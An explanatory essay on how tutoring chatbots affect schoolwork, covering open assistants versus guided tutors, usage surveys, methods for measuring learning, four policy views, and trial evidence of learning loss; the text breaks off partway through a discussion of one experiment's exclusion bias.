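# What happens to schooling when a tutoring AI answers every question

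## What a tutoring AI does and how learning from it is measured

A tutoring AI is a language model (a program that writes replies to questions in ordinary words) that a student uses for schoolwork. It may be a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, or a teaching product that gives a language model instructions about how to treat a learner, such as Khanmigo from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. General chatbots reached the public in late 2022, and most teenagers in rich countries now use one for school at least occasionally.

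Current models can solve the problems that schools set in every subject. They do algebra, balance chemical equations, translate French and write essays on *Macbeth*. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, gave homework assignments to the AI Mode in Google's search engine, which completed all of them (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). Whether a student gets an answer therefore depends on how the model is set up. The same model can be an open assistant, which gives the answer or the full solution whenever the student asks, or a guided tutor, which gives questions and hints before the answer or instead of it.

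### One equation, three kinds of help

Take the equation 3(x − 4) = 18, which a student might meet at twelve or thirteen.

The shortest reply is just the answer, x = 10. It is correct and the student can copy it in two seconds, but it doesn't show how to solve the problem.

An open assistant will more often produce a worked example, a full solution for the student to study:

- 3(x − 4) = 18
- x − 4 = 6, dividing both sides by 3
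- x = 10, adding 4 to both sides
- Check: 3 × (10 − 4) = 3 × 6 = 18

The worked solution contains everything a student needs to learn the method, provided the student reads it. A student in a hurry copies the last line, or the whole solution if the teacher wants to see working.

A guided tutor breaks the same solution into hints and waits for a reply after each one:

1. Three times something makes 18. What is the something?
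2. So x − 4 is 6. What would undo the "minus 4"?
3. Put your value back into the equation. Does it come to 18?

Here the student does the arithmetic and, more importantly, decides what to do at each step. The student's replies also reveal mistakes. A common one is to multiply only the first term in the bracket, turning 3(x − 4) = 18 into 3x − 4 = 18, which gives 7⅓. A student who sees only the correct answer learns that 7⅓ is wrong but not why, and is likely to make the same mistake in the next equation. A tutor that has the student's working can ask what 3 times 4 is and where the result went.

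Hints of this sort are a form of scaffolding, temporary help that lets a student do a step they could not do alone. The help has to fade as the student improves, so by the tenth equation the student should no longer need the first hint. Hints can also fail by revealing too much. "Could you divide by 3 to get x − 4 = 6, and then add 4?" is a worked example phrased as a question. This failure, in which a guided tutor gives away the solution it was meant to hold back, is called answer leakage.

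Students can use the same kind of help in different ways. One student tries an equation, gets stuck, asks for the full solution and studies it. Another pastes in the whole worksheet and hands in the AI's answers. Their homework may look identical, but the second student is outsourcing, which means having the AI do the assignment and skipping the thinking it was meant to require.

### How many students use one, and for what

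The most recent detailed American figures come from the Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2026. Seven in ten used AI tools for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from the previous autumn, found 54%. Part of the difference comes from wording, since Pew asked about chatbots and Common Sense Media asked about AI tools in general, including writing aids such as Grammarly. Repeated surveys of students during 2025 by the research organisation RAND give clearer evidence of growth. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that in these surveys the share using AI for homework rose between May and December from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school.

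Other countries look similar. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, first asked about AI in 2025. On average across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, only 14% of students never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the listed school tasks, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% used one at least weekly "to help me learn". In Germany, a 2026 survey of 12- to 19-year-olds found that 92% had used AI and that three-quarters of those had used it for homework or learning, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026). At university, Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half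 two years earlier.

Students use AI both to get answers and to help with their own work. Among American teenagers who used AI for school, 63% got answers from it. Some corrected the answer from their own knowledge (35%) or rewrote it to sound like themselves (31%), and 25% used it unchanged, which is about one in six of all American teenagers. But 77% used AI without taking an answer, to get started, check finished work or get comments on a draft. Many did both. British undergraduates most often wanted a concept explained (61%) or an article summarised (49%). Only 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024.

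Of the American teenagers who use AI for school, 68% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. By default, a general chatbot mostly behaves as an open assistant, so that is what most of these students have.

All of these numbers are self-reported, and students have reasons to underreport. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that ordinary surveys of high-school students show little or no rise in cheating since ChatGPT appeared. Surveys that use techniques to reduce embarrassment find that 20% to 34% of college students admit to cheating with AI. The share of students who simply take the AI's answers is probably higher than the surveys show.

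### Why a practice score can rise while learning falls

Suppose a teacher sets twenty equations like 3(x − 4) = 18 and a student using an AI assistant gets all twenty right. That mark is a practice score, which measures how well the student does while the AI is available. Because it reflects the student and the AI together, it would be twenty whether the student had learned the method from the solutions or had learned nothing. Homework was never perfect evidence of learning, since siblings and friends could help, but a page of correct algebra used to mean that some person had probably worked through it.

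Practice scores can also rise while learning falls, because the assistant takes over the steps that the student would have got wrong, which are the steps the student most needed to practise. The reverse can happen with a guided tutor. Working through hints is slow and the student makes mistakes along the way, so they may get a lower mark on the worksheet even though they have learned more.

Rismanchian and colleagues, several of whom work for the publisher McGraw Hill, used records from ALEKS, the company's online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to move things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% on unsupervised tests and fell by 25% on supervised ones. (Odds are the ratio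 of right answers to wrong ones. For a student who used to get 75 in 100 right, a 25% fall in the odds means about 69, and an 85% rise means about 85.) The size of the supervised fall is quite uncertain, because the estimate is based on only 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%. Still, someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were getting much better at mathematics.

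Students' own impressions are also inconclusive. In the Common Sense Media survey, 66% of users agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, so some must have held both views.

An unassisted test, which students take without AI, shows whether they have learned. Somebody has to supervise it, because otherwise students could use AI and the score would only reflect assisted practice. The questions should be new, so that a student who has merely remembered "x = 10" gets no credit. For example, the test could include 5(x + 2) = 35, as well as 4(2x − 1) = 28 to check whether the student can still use the method when the equation changes slightly. It also helps to wait some weeks before testing, because students can often repeat a method ten minutes after seeing it but not a month later. Even a good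 unassisted test measures only what students can do alone, and people disagree about how far that should remain the purpose of school.

### Reading the numbers

Comparing students who use AI with students who don't is a poor way to measure its effect on learning, because the groups can differ in other ways. In PISA 2025, students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than students who did. AI may have lowered the users' scores, or students who were already struggling may have turned to it more. The OECD found that non-users tend to come from poorer families, which would usually go with lower scores, but were readier to ask for help than occasional users, which might go with higher ones. It does not claim to know what caused the gap.

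A **randomised trial** uses chance to decide which students get the tutor. Suppose 200 students volunteer, and 100 are randomly assigned to a guided tutor and 100 to their usual homework. A month later, all 200 sit the same unassisted test. The tutor group averages 64 marks and the other group, called the control group, averages 60. Because the groups were chosen by chance, they should be similar in ability, family background and motivation, so the best estimate of the tutor's effect is 4 marks. Researchers often randomise whole classes or schools instead, since students who sit together share their tools.

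How much a gain of four marks means depends on how widely marks vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread, and an **SD effect** is the gain divided by the SD. If the SD on this test is 20 marks, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If the SD were 10, the same gain would be 0.4 SD. Dividing by the SD puts different tests on one scale, though a narrow test on exactly what the tutor taught tends to produce larger effects than a broad exam. An effect of 0.2 SD is larger than it sounds. PISA's designers built its scale around an SD of 100 points, so the 20-point gap above is about 0.2 SD, which the OECD equates to around a year of schooling.

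The size of an effect does not show how certain it is. With 100 students in each group and an SD of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that 4-mark gain is about −1.5 to 9.5, so the tutor may have had no effect. With 400 in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 1 to 7.

Students ignore much of what schools offer them. Suppose only 40 of the 100 students in the tutor group ever open the tutor. Those 40 average 73 marks and the other 60 average 58, so the whole group averages 64, compared with 60 for the control group. An **intention-to-treat** analysis counts everyone who was offered the tutor, whether or not they used it, and gives a gain of 64 − 60 = 4 marks. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the tutor for the whole school needs this figure. If the offer did nothing for the students who ignored it, the gain among those who used it was 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 marks. Comparing the users' 73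 with the control group's 60 gives 13 marks, which is the wrong estimate because the students who used the tutor were probably stronger to begin with.

Researchers often can't assign students to use AI at random, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once. They can instead use **difference-in-differences**, which compares the change in users' scores with the change in non-users' scores. Suppose that over a year the average score fell from 70 to 68 among students who took up AI and rose from 60 to 64 among those who did not. The estimated effect of AI is −2 − 4 = −6 marks. Comparing only the final scores would make AI look harmless or even helpful, because the users are still ahead. The method assumes that without AI the users would also have gained 4 marks. Researchers check whether the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which makes the assumption more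 believable but doesn't prove it.

The ALEKS study applies the same logic to kinds of problem instead of kinds of student, with graph problems as the comparison group. Before ChatGPT, results on graph problems and other problems had followed similar trends on the supervised tests. But a student can photograph a graph and ask a chatbot where the line should go. If many do, results on the graph problems will also shift, and the method will understate the effect of AI.

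## Four views of what should happen when a student asks

A student stuck on 3(x − 4) = 18 asks an AI for help. Some school systems now hold that a twelve-year-old should have no AI to ask. Many researchers, and some of the companies that make chatbots, want the AI to help but withhold the answer. Others would let it give the answer if it explains it well. Still others think the reply matters less than the school's arrangements, such as whether homework counts towards a grade and whether the student has to sit an exam alone.

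Proponents of all four views accept that students learn by thinking about the material. They disagree about which arrangement gets a student to think and who may impose it. Hardly anyone applies a single view to every age and task.

### Keep AI out of practice

New York City's public schools opened the 2026–27 year with a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from age two through eighth grade (about age 14). The rule affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, restricted access for students of every age while it reviews its safeguards, K-12 Dive reported. Norway had already set rules in June. Pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI, those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and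 those aged 17 to 19 should learn to use it well enough for work and further study (Solsvik, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, 2026).

The officials behind these rules emphasize effort. Kamar Samuels, chancellor of New York City's schools, said that children learn by wrestling with hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again: "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, warned that young children who use AI are more likely to skip important steps in their education.

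Psychologists have good evidence that the effort of recalling material helps students remember it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters in four sittings. One group read the passage in all four, about 14 times altogether. Another group read it three or four times in the first sitting and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without feedback. On a test five minutes later, the readers recalled 83% of the passage and the self-testers 71%. Among students tested after a week instead, the readers recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. The self-testers had longer sittings, ten minutes against five. But in an earlier experiment with equal times, students who practiced recalling a passage once remembered 56% of it after a week, compared with 42% for those who reread it once.

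Retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory, strengthens the memory more than studying the material again. It is one of what Robert Bjork named desirable difficulties, conditions that slow students down during practice but leave them knowing more later. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) lists several others, including spacing study out instead of cramming, varying the conditions of practice, and mixing different kinds of problems. In one experiment it describes, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids, either one solid at a time or with the solids mixed up. A week later, the students who had mixed them solved 63% of new problems, and the others solved 20%.

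Bjork and Bjork explain these results by separating two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well it is connected to everything else the person knows. Performance in the moment depends only on retrieval strength. A student who has just read "divide both sides by 3" can do the next equation easily, but because the rule is already so accessible, more practice adds little storage strength. Working to recall the rule adds more. Producing an answer also adds more than receiving one. When you look up something you could have worked out, they write, you "rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". They were writing before chatbots, and an open assistant makes looking things up almost effortless.

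In *Unwanted Ease*, the psychologist Althea Need Kaminske writes that early findings on AI repeat a pattern memory researchers know from cramming and rereading, in which the easier way of studying gives better results during practice and worse ones afterwards. Students have always had easier options, but AI is easier than any of them.

There are two arguments for setting the strictest rules for younger children. Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use. The other argument is that younger children are still learning the foundations. A seventeen-year-old who has AI write a summary already knows how to read, while a child who has AI sound out the words may never learn to. This is plausible, but the laboratory evidence doesn't establish it, since the subjects in both of Roediger and Karpicke's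 experiments were undergraduates. Bjork and Bjork do describe an experiment with children, but it tested beanbag throwing. Eight- and twelve-year-olds who practised at varied distances hit the target more accurately than children who had practised at the test distance.

Others who hold this view rely on a broader assessment of risk. A Brookings Institution report of January 2026 judged that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh its benefits. Mishra, who served on its task force, describes the method in *An AI Premortem* (2026) as a "premortem", in which people imagine a future failure and ask what would cause it. The team consulted more than 500 people across 50 countries and reviewed over 400 studies. Rebecca Winthrop of Brookings described the main worry as "shortcutting learning so that you have less cognitive development", according to Piedmont Exedra's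 *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*. The report is an informed judgement about what could go wrong, and it does not measure how often it does. In April 2026, 120 organisations and 142 experts went further and called for a five-year pause on generative AI in schools, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). Besides learning, their statement, Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), names privacy, mental health, the professional role of teachers and the environment, so better test scores alone would not satisfy the signatories.

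Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school pupils, apart from research that AI companies had sponsored. Two weeks earlier, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had published *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, which reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. A foundation, Canadian research councils and a poverty-research centre paid for the trial, which found a small and only marginally significant gain for some students. This is weak evidence for using AI, but it means the mayor's claim was slightly too strong.

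Critics' first objection is that a ban is hard to enforce, especially on homework. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), the Los Angeles moratorium applies to school devices, and neither district can control the phones children use at home. Enforcement is hard even inside school, because publishers have built AI into so many products. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls a ban "very difficult" to carry out. New York has had to discontinue more than 38 programs or disable their AI features, and it will drop any product whose AI it can't turn off. The rule therefore works best in the classroom, where teachers could already see what pupils were doing. Its defenders can reply that a classroom without AI is still worth having, especially for children too young to have much homework or their own phone.

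### Help, but hold the answer back

A tutor has to decide how much help to give. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on algebra tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), giving information keeps the student accurate and saves time, while withholding it makes the student recall what they already know and produce the solution. A student who gets too little help flounders, and one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work.

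The tutoring software of that period dealt with the dilemma through hint sequences. A student who got stuck pressed a help button and could press it again for something more specific. For 3(x − 4) = 18 the sequence might run:

1. You want x on its own. What is the bracket multiplied by?
2. To undo a multiplication, divide both sides by the same number.
3. Divide both sides by 3 and write x − 4 = 6.

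The last hint gives the step away so that nobody stays stuck, and the student still has to do the next step. But a bored student can press the button three times, copy the line and carry on. Designers have to decide how long a student must wait for each hint and whether to offer the last one at all. Koedinger and Aleven regarded the right balance as an open problem.

A language model could improve on these sequences by replying to what the student wrote, including a mistake with the bracket that a fixed hint about dividing by 3 would not address. But general chatbots tend to give too much help. Macina and colleagues say this is because developers train them on text full of questions followed by answers and reward them for being helpful immediately.

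Those who want to hold the answer back also have a theory about what the student should do meanwhile. Macina and colleagues draw on a framework by psychologists Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie, which ranks activities by how much the student contributes. The lowest level is passive reception, such as reading a solution. The next is active work on the material, such as underlining or copying out steps, followed by constructive work, such as explaining a step in one's own words. The highest is interactive work, in which two people build on each other's explanations. Chi and Wylie expect students to learn more at each higher level. An AI that asks "why did you divide first?" moves the student from reading to explaining.

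Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich who co-wrote *The Assistance Dilemma*, has defended struggle more strongly than most. In his method, productive failure, students attempt a hard problem before anyone has taught them how to solve it. For example, ninth-graders who haven't learned about standard deviation get the yearly goal totals of several footballers and have to invent a way to decide which player is the most consistent. They try averages, ranges and graphs, and almost none of them reach the standard formula. The teacher then teaches the formula to students who already know what it is for, comparing it with their attempts and showing what each one missed.

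Students who take this route do better than students who get the lesson before the problems. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) cites an average gain of about 0.36 SD, rising to about 0.58 SD where teachers followed the method closely. Those gains would move a middle student to roughly the 64th and 72nd percentiles.

Research on productive failure supports making students try a problem before they get an explanation. People often cite it in favour of tutors that withhold answers, but it doesn't support a tutor that never explains. Both groups in such comparisons get a full explanation, and the only difference is whether it comes before or after the attempt. A tutor that starts hinting in the first minute would also interrupt the struggle that Kapur wants. Brcic and Frljic, of the University of Zagreb, therefore want AI absent from the first attempt and would bring in a hint-giving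 tutor only after it.

AI companies have adopted at least the outline of this view. OpenAI's Study Mode for ChatGPT replies with questions and hints instead of direct answers, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a similar Learning Mode. Drew Bent, who works on education at Anthropic, said that students themselves worry about shortcuts and talk of "brain rot", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) argues that tools should preserve the student's effort and teach students that struggling is a normal part of learning, not a sign of failure. Teaching this matters because students tend to take difficulty as evidence that a method isn't working and give up on it.

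Students can also turn Study Mode off at any time and go back to an ordinary chatbot, which most of them already use. The students most likely to stay with a guided tutor are the ones who wanted to learn anyway. Even a student who cannot leave may lose interest. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), a guided version of GPT-4 avoided the harm that an open version did to high-school students, but produced no gain over having no AI. One possible reason, Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest, is that students stopped engaging once they realised the guided version would not give them answers.

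### Give the answer and explain it

The case for answering starts with beginners, who may not know enough to use a hint. "What would undo the minus 4?" is a good question for a student who half knows the method, but a student who has never seen an equation with a bracket in it doesn't know that solving it means undoing operations. Bjork and Bjork likewise concede that a difficulty is desirable only if the student has the background to meet it successfully.

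Cognitive load theory, developed by the Australian psychologist John Sweller, explains why. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and a pattern stored there can count as a single item in working memory. Someone who has solved hundreds of equations sees 3(x − 4) = 18 as one familiar pattern, while a beginner sees a 3, a bracket, a letter, a minus sign and an equals sign. The beginner also has to remember the goal, compare it with the current line, think of possible moves and try each in turn. This search can fill working memory so completely that the student finds the answer without noticing why the method worked.

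A worked example removes the search for a solution, so the student can spend all their attention on how each line follows from the one before. Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this with algebra in 1985. Students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving problems. The advantage held only for problems with the same structure as the examples, so it might have helped with 5(x + 2) = 35 but not with 4(2x − 1) = 28. In 2006 Sweller, Paul Kirschner and Richard Clark used the theory in a much-cited paper to attack teaching with minimal guidance, including discovery learning and problem-based learning. They argued that beginners need explicit instruction, and that the advantage of guidance fades only once students know enough to guide themselves.

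That last point is called the expertise reversal effect. Brcic and Frljic describe it as support that helps a novice but becomes redundant, or even harmful, for someone further along. A student who can already solve the equation may learn less from reading a four-line solution than from solving it. So in the strongest version of this view, the AI would begin with a complete solution, then give the next one with the last line missing, then with the last two missing, until the student is solving the whole equation. By that stage it would be doing much the same thing as a tutor that starts with hints, but the two differ in how they help a beginner.

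Kapur disagrees, and would have the same newcomer attempt the problem first. Experiments support each side, and part of the explanation may be that they have often studied different tasks. Sweller's early evidence concerns procedures, such as solving an equation, that a beginner can hardly invent. Kapur's problems are about concepts, such as what it means for scores to be consistent, where students have everyday ideas to try out. If that is right, the better reply depends on the question, and a tutor will make predictable mistakes whether it always answers or always holds back.

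Some recent evidence favours open access even for students who are reading about concepts. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some university students an AI tutor throughout a study session on economics and made others read alone for the first ten minutes. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that the enforced reading would help, but the students with open access scored 0.21 SD higher on the unassisted test. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066, against a threshold of 0.05), so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that holding the tutor back helped. Students with open access took up the tutor gradually as they read, while the others sent it a burst of questions as soon as they could. The gains went mainly to students who began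 with lower scores and who reported being good at avoiding procrastination and distraction.

The rest of the case is moral. An undergraduate who asks how a proof goes is usually an adult, and adults normally decide for themselves how to study. Publishers sell solution manuals, textbooks print answers at the back, and librarians hand over books without making readers guess the contents first. A tutor that withholds answers also has to guess why the student is asking. The student may have already spent an hour on the problem, or want to check a finished answer, or need one formula for a project on something else. In each case, the tutor would be answering a reasonable request with a question. OpenAI lets students switch Study Mode off, which leaves this choice with them.

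The argument is weaker for a nine-year-old, who does not choose whether to attend school or what to learn there. Few people think that respect for children requires letting them skip long division. The balance changes somewhere between nine and nineteen, but no theory of learning, including cognitive load theory, can determine the age.

Critics of this view argue that students can read an explanation without learning from it. A good solution is pleasant to read and gives the reader a feeling of understanding. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) bases the objection on retrieval practice, holding that going over an AI's solution is not enough unless the student later has to recall the method unaided and apply it to a problem with the same underlying structure. A tutor could be built to require that, but a student using an open assistant can stop at any point.

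The same research undermines the case for letting students choose, since students are poor judges of what teaches them. Roediger and Karpicke asked their students how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale of 1 to 7. Those who had only reread it gave the highest rating, 4.8, against 4.0 for those who had tested themselves three times, but they remembered the least. In an experiment on recognising painters' styles that Bjork and Bjork describe, most participants learned better when the researchers mixed different artists' paintings together, but even after the test most believed that seeing one artist at a time had worked better. A defender of choice can still say that people are entitled to make mistakes about their own studying, but it is hard to argue that students' choices will serve them well.

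### Change what homework and exams reward

All three positions so far concern what the AI does. Some economists and assessment specialists think this focus is mistaken, because a student who wants only a finished worksheet will get one from whatever tool is available. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the question "behavioral as much as technological". A good explanation helps only if something leads the student to think about it.

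The same AI gives students more or less reason to copy depending on how homework is graded. Suppose homework counts for 30% of the final mark and an exam for 70%. A student who does the homework alone averages 70, and one who hands in the AI's work gets 100. Copying immediately adds 30 × 0.3 = 9 points to the final mark and saves many evenings. To make up those 9 points, doing the homework would have to raise the exam mark by 9 ÷ 0.7, or about 13 points, and the student would have to believe in October that it will do so in June. If homework counts for nothing, copying it adds nothing to the final mark and can only lower the exam mark.

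The best evidence that students' behaviour matters comes from China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one county, using data on their homework marks and the time each assignment took. About 81% of those who used AI got high marks in less time than even the fastest students without AI, which suggests they outsourced the work. Their exam results suffered badly. But the AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, and they had not started out as stronger students. The students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. Still, both groups had the same chatbots to choose from, so it is hard to attribute the contrast to how the chatbots responded.

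Proposals for changing the incentives mostly involve supervision. In Norway, the members of parliament Monica Molvær, Ola Svenneby and Mathilde Tybring-Gjedde put forward a motion on preventing cheating with AI (Kunnskapsdepartementet, *Representantforslag 241 S (2025-2026) om å forhindre juks med kunstig intelligens*, 2026). They wanted every school to have a secure browser for written tests throughout the year, and more exams with limited aids, including oral ones (Stortinget, 2026). The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to bar AI from nearly all graded work from summer 2026 and allow it only for research, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

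Brcic and Frljic describe the University of Sydney's "two-lane" model, which separates assessments more clearly. Some take place under secure conditions to establish what students have learned, while others are open and meant to help them learn. The university doesn't have to police AI in the open lane because it doesn't rely on that work as proof of learning.

Teachers can also ask students to show their thinking. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that students solve problems in class with limited resources, talk aloud while they reason, and hand in annotated drafts and revision logs. It justifies this with the idea of desirable difficulties, so this view can come close to keeping AI out of practice, but it still lets students use any AI while preparing.

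*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) proposes the boldest version, a course without lectures. Students get explanations from an AI when they need them and sit a graded closed-book test every week. The AI acts as an open assistant, and the test a few days later gives students a reason to learn from its answers. The test should also teach, because recalling something strengthens the memory of it. This benefit of retrieval practice is the main scientific support for keeping AI away from children, but it equally supports letting undergraduates use AI freely and testing them often.

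Students in the Chinese county, however, already had nearly everything that this view recommends. They sat closed-book exams every month, and a single national exam decides who goes to college. Four-fifths of the AI users seem to have outsourced their homework anyway, which suggests that a distant exam, even one with enormous stakes, is not enough to stop fifteen-year-olds from doing so. Supporters of reform can answer that monthly exams are too infrequent, or that homework should have moved into the classroom, and they may be right. But changing the incentives would then take much more than adding exams.

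Incentives can also change students' behavior without changing what they learn. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues required some students to get three answers in a row right before moving on, so that copying one answer from the AI would not be enough. These students practiced more, and many more of them reached three in a row. The rule alone did not clearly improve scores on a test a week later. Results were more promising when the rule was combined with an AI tutor that gave structured help after mistakes. How the tutor responds therefore seems to matter, at least when students have a reason to keep working.

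*Evaluation in the Age of AI* concedes that its methods take more resources than marking one finished piece of work. A teacher who gives each of 150 students a ten-minute oral exam will spend 25 hours on it. Schools would also test more, partly to solve a problem that lies outside the test. Shy or slow students may do worse under supervision for reasons that have little to do with learning.

### Where they part

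Most real policies mix the four views. New York keeps AI away from its younger pupils, but some of its high-school mathematics classes will use Edia, a program that coaches students step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Students will use it for no more than 20 minutes a week, with a teacher supervising. Brcic and Frljic propose a similar mixture for a single lesson. The student makes a first attempt without AI, gets hints from a guided tutor, studies a worked example that the AI may supply, practises on varied problems, and finally takes an unaided test. Brcic and Frljic warn teachers that if the AI makes the task feel effortless, it is in the wrong place in the lesson.

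A sequence like this satisfies a little of everybody's theory, though Sweller's followers would want the worked example earlier for a true beginner. It also assumes a teacher who can control when the AI appears, which at home nobody does. The remaining disagreements are partly about facts and partly about values:

1. **How much do students lose when AI does the work, and who loses most?** The case for keeping AI out of practice depends on losses that are large and lasting, especially among the young. If they are small, or if students recover as they learn to use the tools, a ban costs more than it protects.
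2. **Is this loss different from earlier ones?** Calculators and search engines also took over work that schools used to set. People who would let the AI answer tend to expect a similar adjustment, and their opponents think a tool that does every step is another matter. There is a question of value here too, since schools may decide that some skills are no longer worth practising by hand.
3. **Do students learn more from hints or from explained answers?** An unassisted test can settle much of this, and the result may well differ between beginners and advanced students, or between procedures and concepts.
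4. **Can developers make a model that holds back well?** A tutor that leaks answers fails those who want effort protected, while one that withholds from a student who is truly lost fails everybody.
5. **Will students use the help, and can homework and exams make them?** The view that incentives come first is a prediction about behaviour, and schools can test it.
6. **Who actually controls what the tutor does?** A school's policy has little force if a company's default setting or a switch on the student's own screen can override it.
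7. **Who ought to decide?** Suppose every factual question had an answer, and hints turned out to teach more than explanations. Someone would still have to say whether a seventeen-year-old may choose the explanation anyway, and whether that decision belongs to the student, a parent, a teacher, a government or the company that built the tutor.

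## How much students lose when AI does the work

Experiments give the cleanest evidence of loss because the researchers decide who gets the AI, but most of them last only minutes or weeks. School records cover years, but the students in them chose whether to use AI, so researchers have to rule out everything else that might have changed. Most of these studies find that students lose something by outsourcing work to AI, but estimates of the loss range from a few exam marks to a collapse in performance.

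### After one practice session

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics in one of three ways and then sat an exam without help. One group used the textbook and other ordinary materials. A second used an open assistant, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third used a guided tutor that ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers and drew on input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school whose researchers led the trial.

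During practice, students with the open assistant scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open-assistant group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks, the open-assistant group would have averaged about 50. The guided-tutor group scored roughly the same as the textbook group, which never had AI.

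The guided group scored 127% higher in practice than the textbook group, so even if the guided group got every problem right, the textbook group can't have averaged more than 44 out of 100. Those textbook students got most of the practice wrong and still did better in the exam than students who had got far more of it right.

The guided tutor may have raised practice scores so much partly because teachers had contributed to it, while plain GPT-4 made mistakes. Strömberg and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered 72% of questions from China's college entrance exam correctly. Current models would do far better, so an open assistant today would probably raise practice scores by more than 48%. The effect on exam scores is harder to guess. Correct explanations are better to learn from, but a student with an assistant that is always right has little reason to check its work.

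Students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial shows that they learned less from about an hour of work, but not whether they were still behind a month later. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, according to a summary, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students in the open-assistant group didn't notice that they had learned less, so they were unlikely to correct the problem themselves.

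Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used the open assistant as a "crutch". Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suspected that people who rely on AI also become quicker to give up. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. For the first two, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them fraction problems that grew from one step to three, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10).

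In the first experiment, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for twelve problems. The researchers had loaded it with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. The control group, who had worked unaided from the start, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

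That gap is too large because of how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But participants with the AI sidebar could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost its weakest participants while the AI group kept them.

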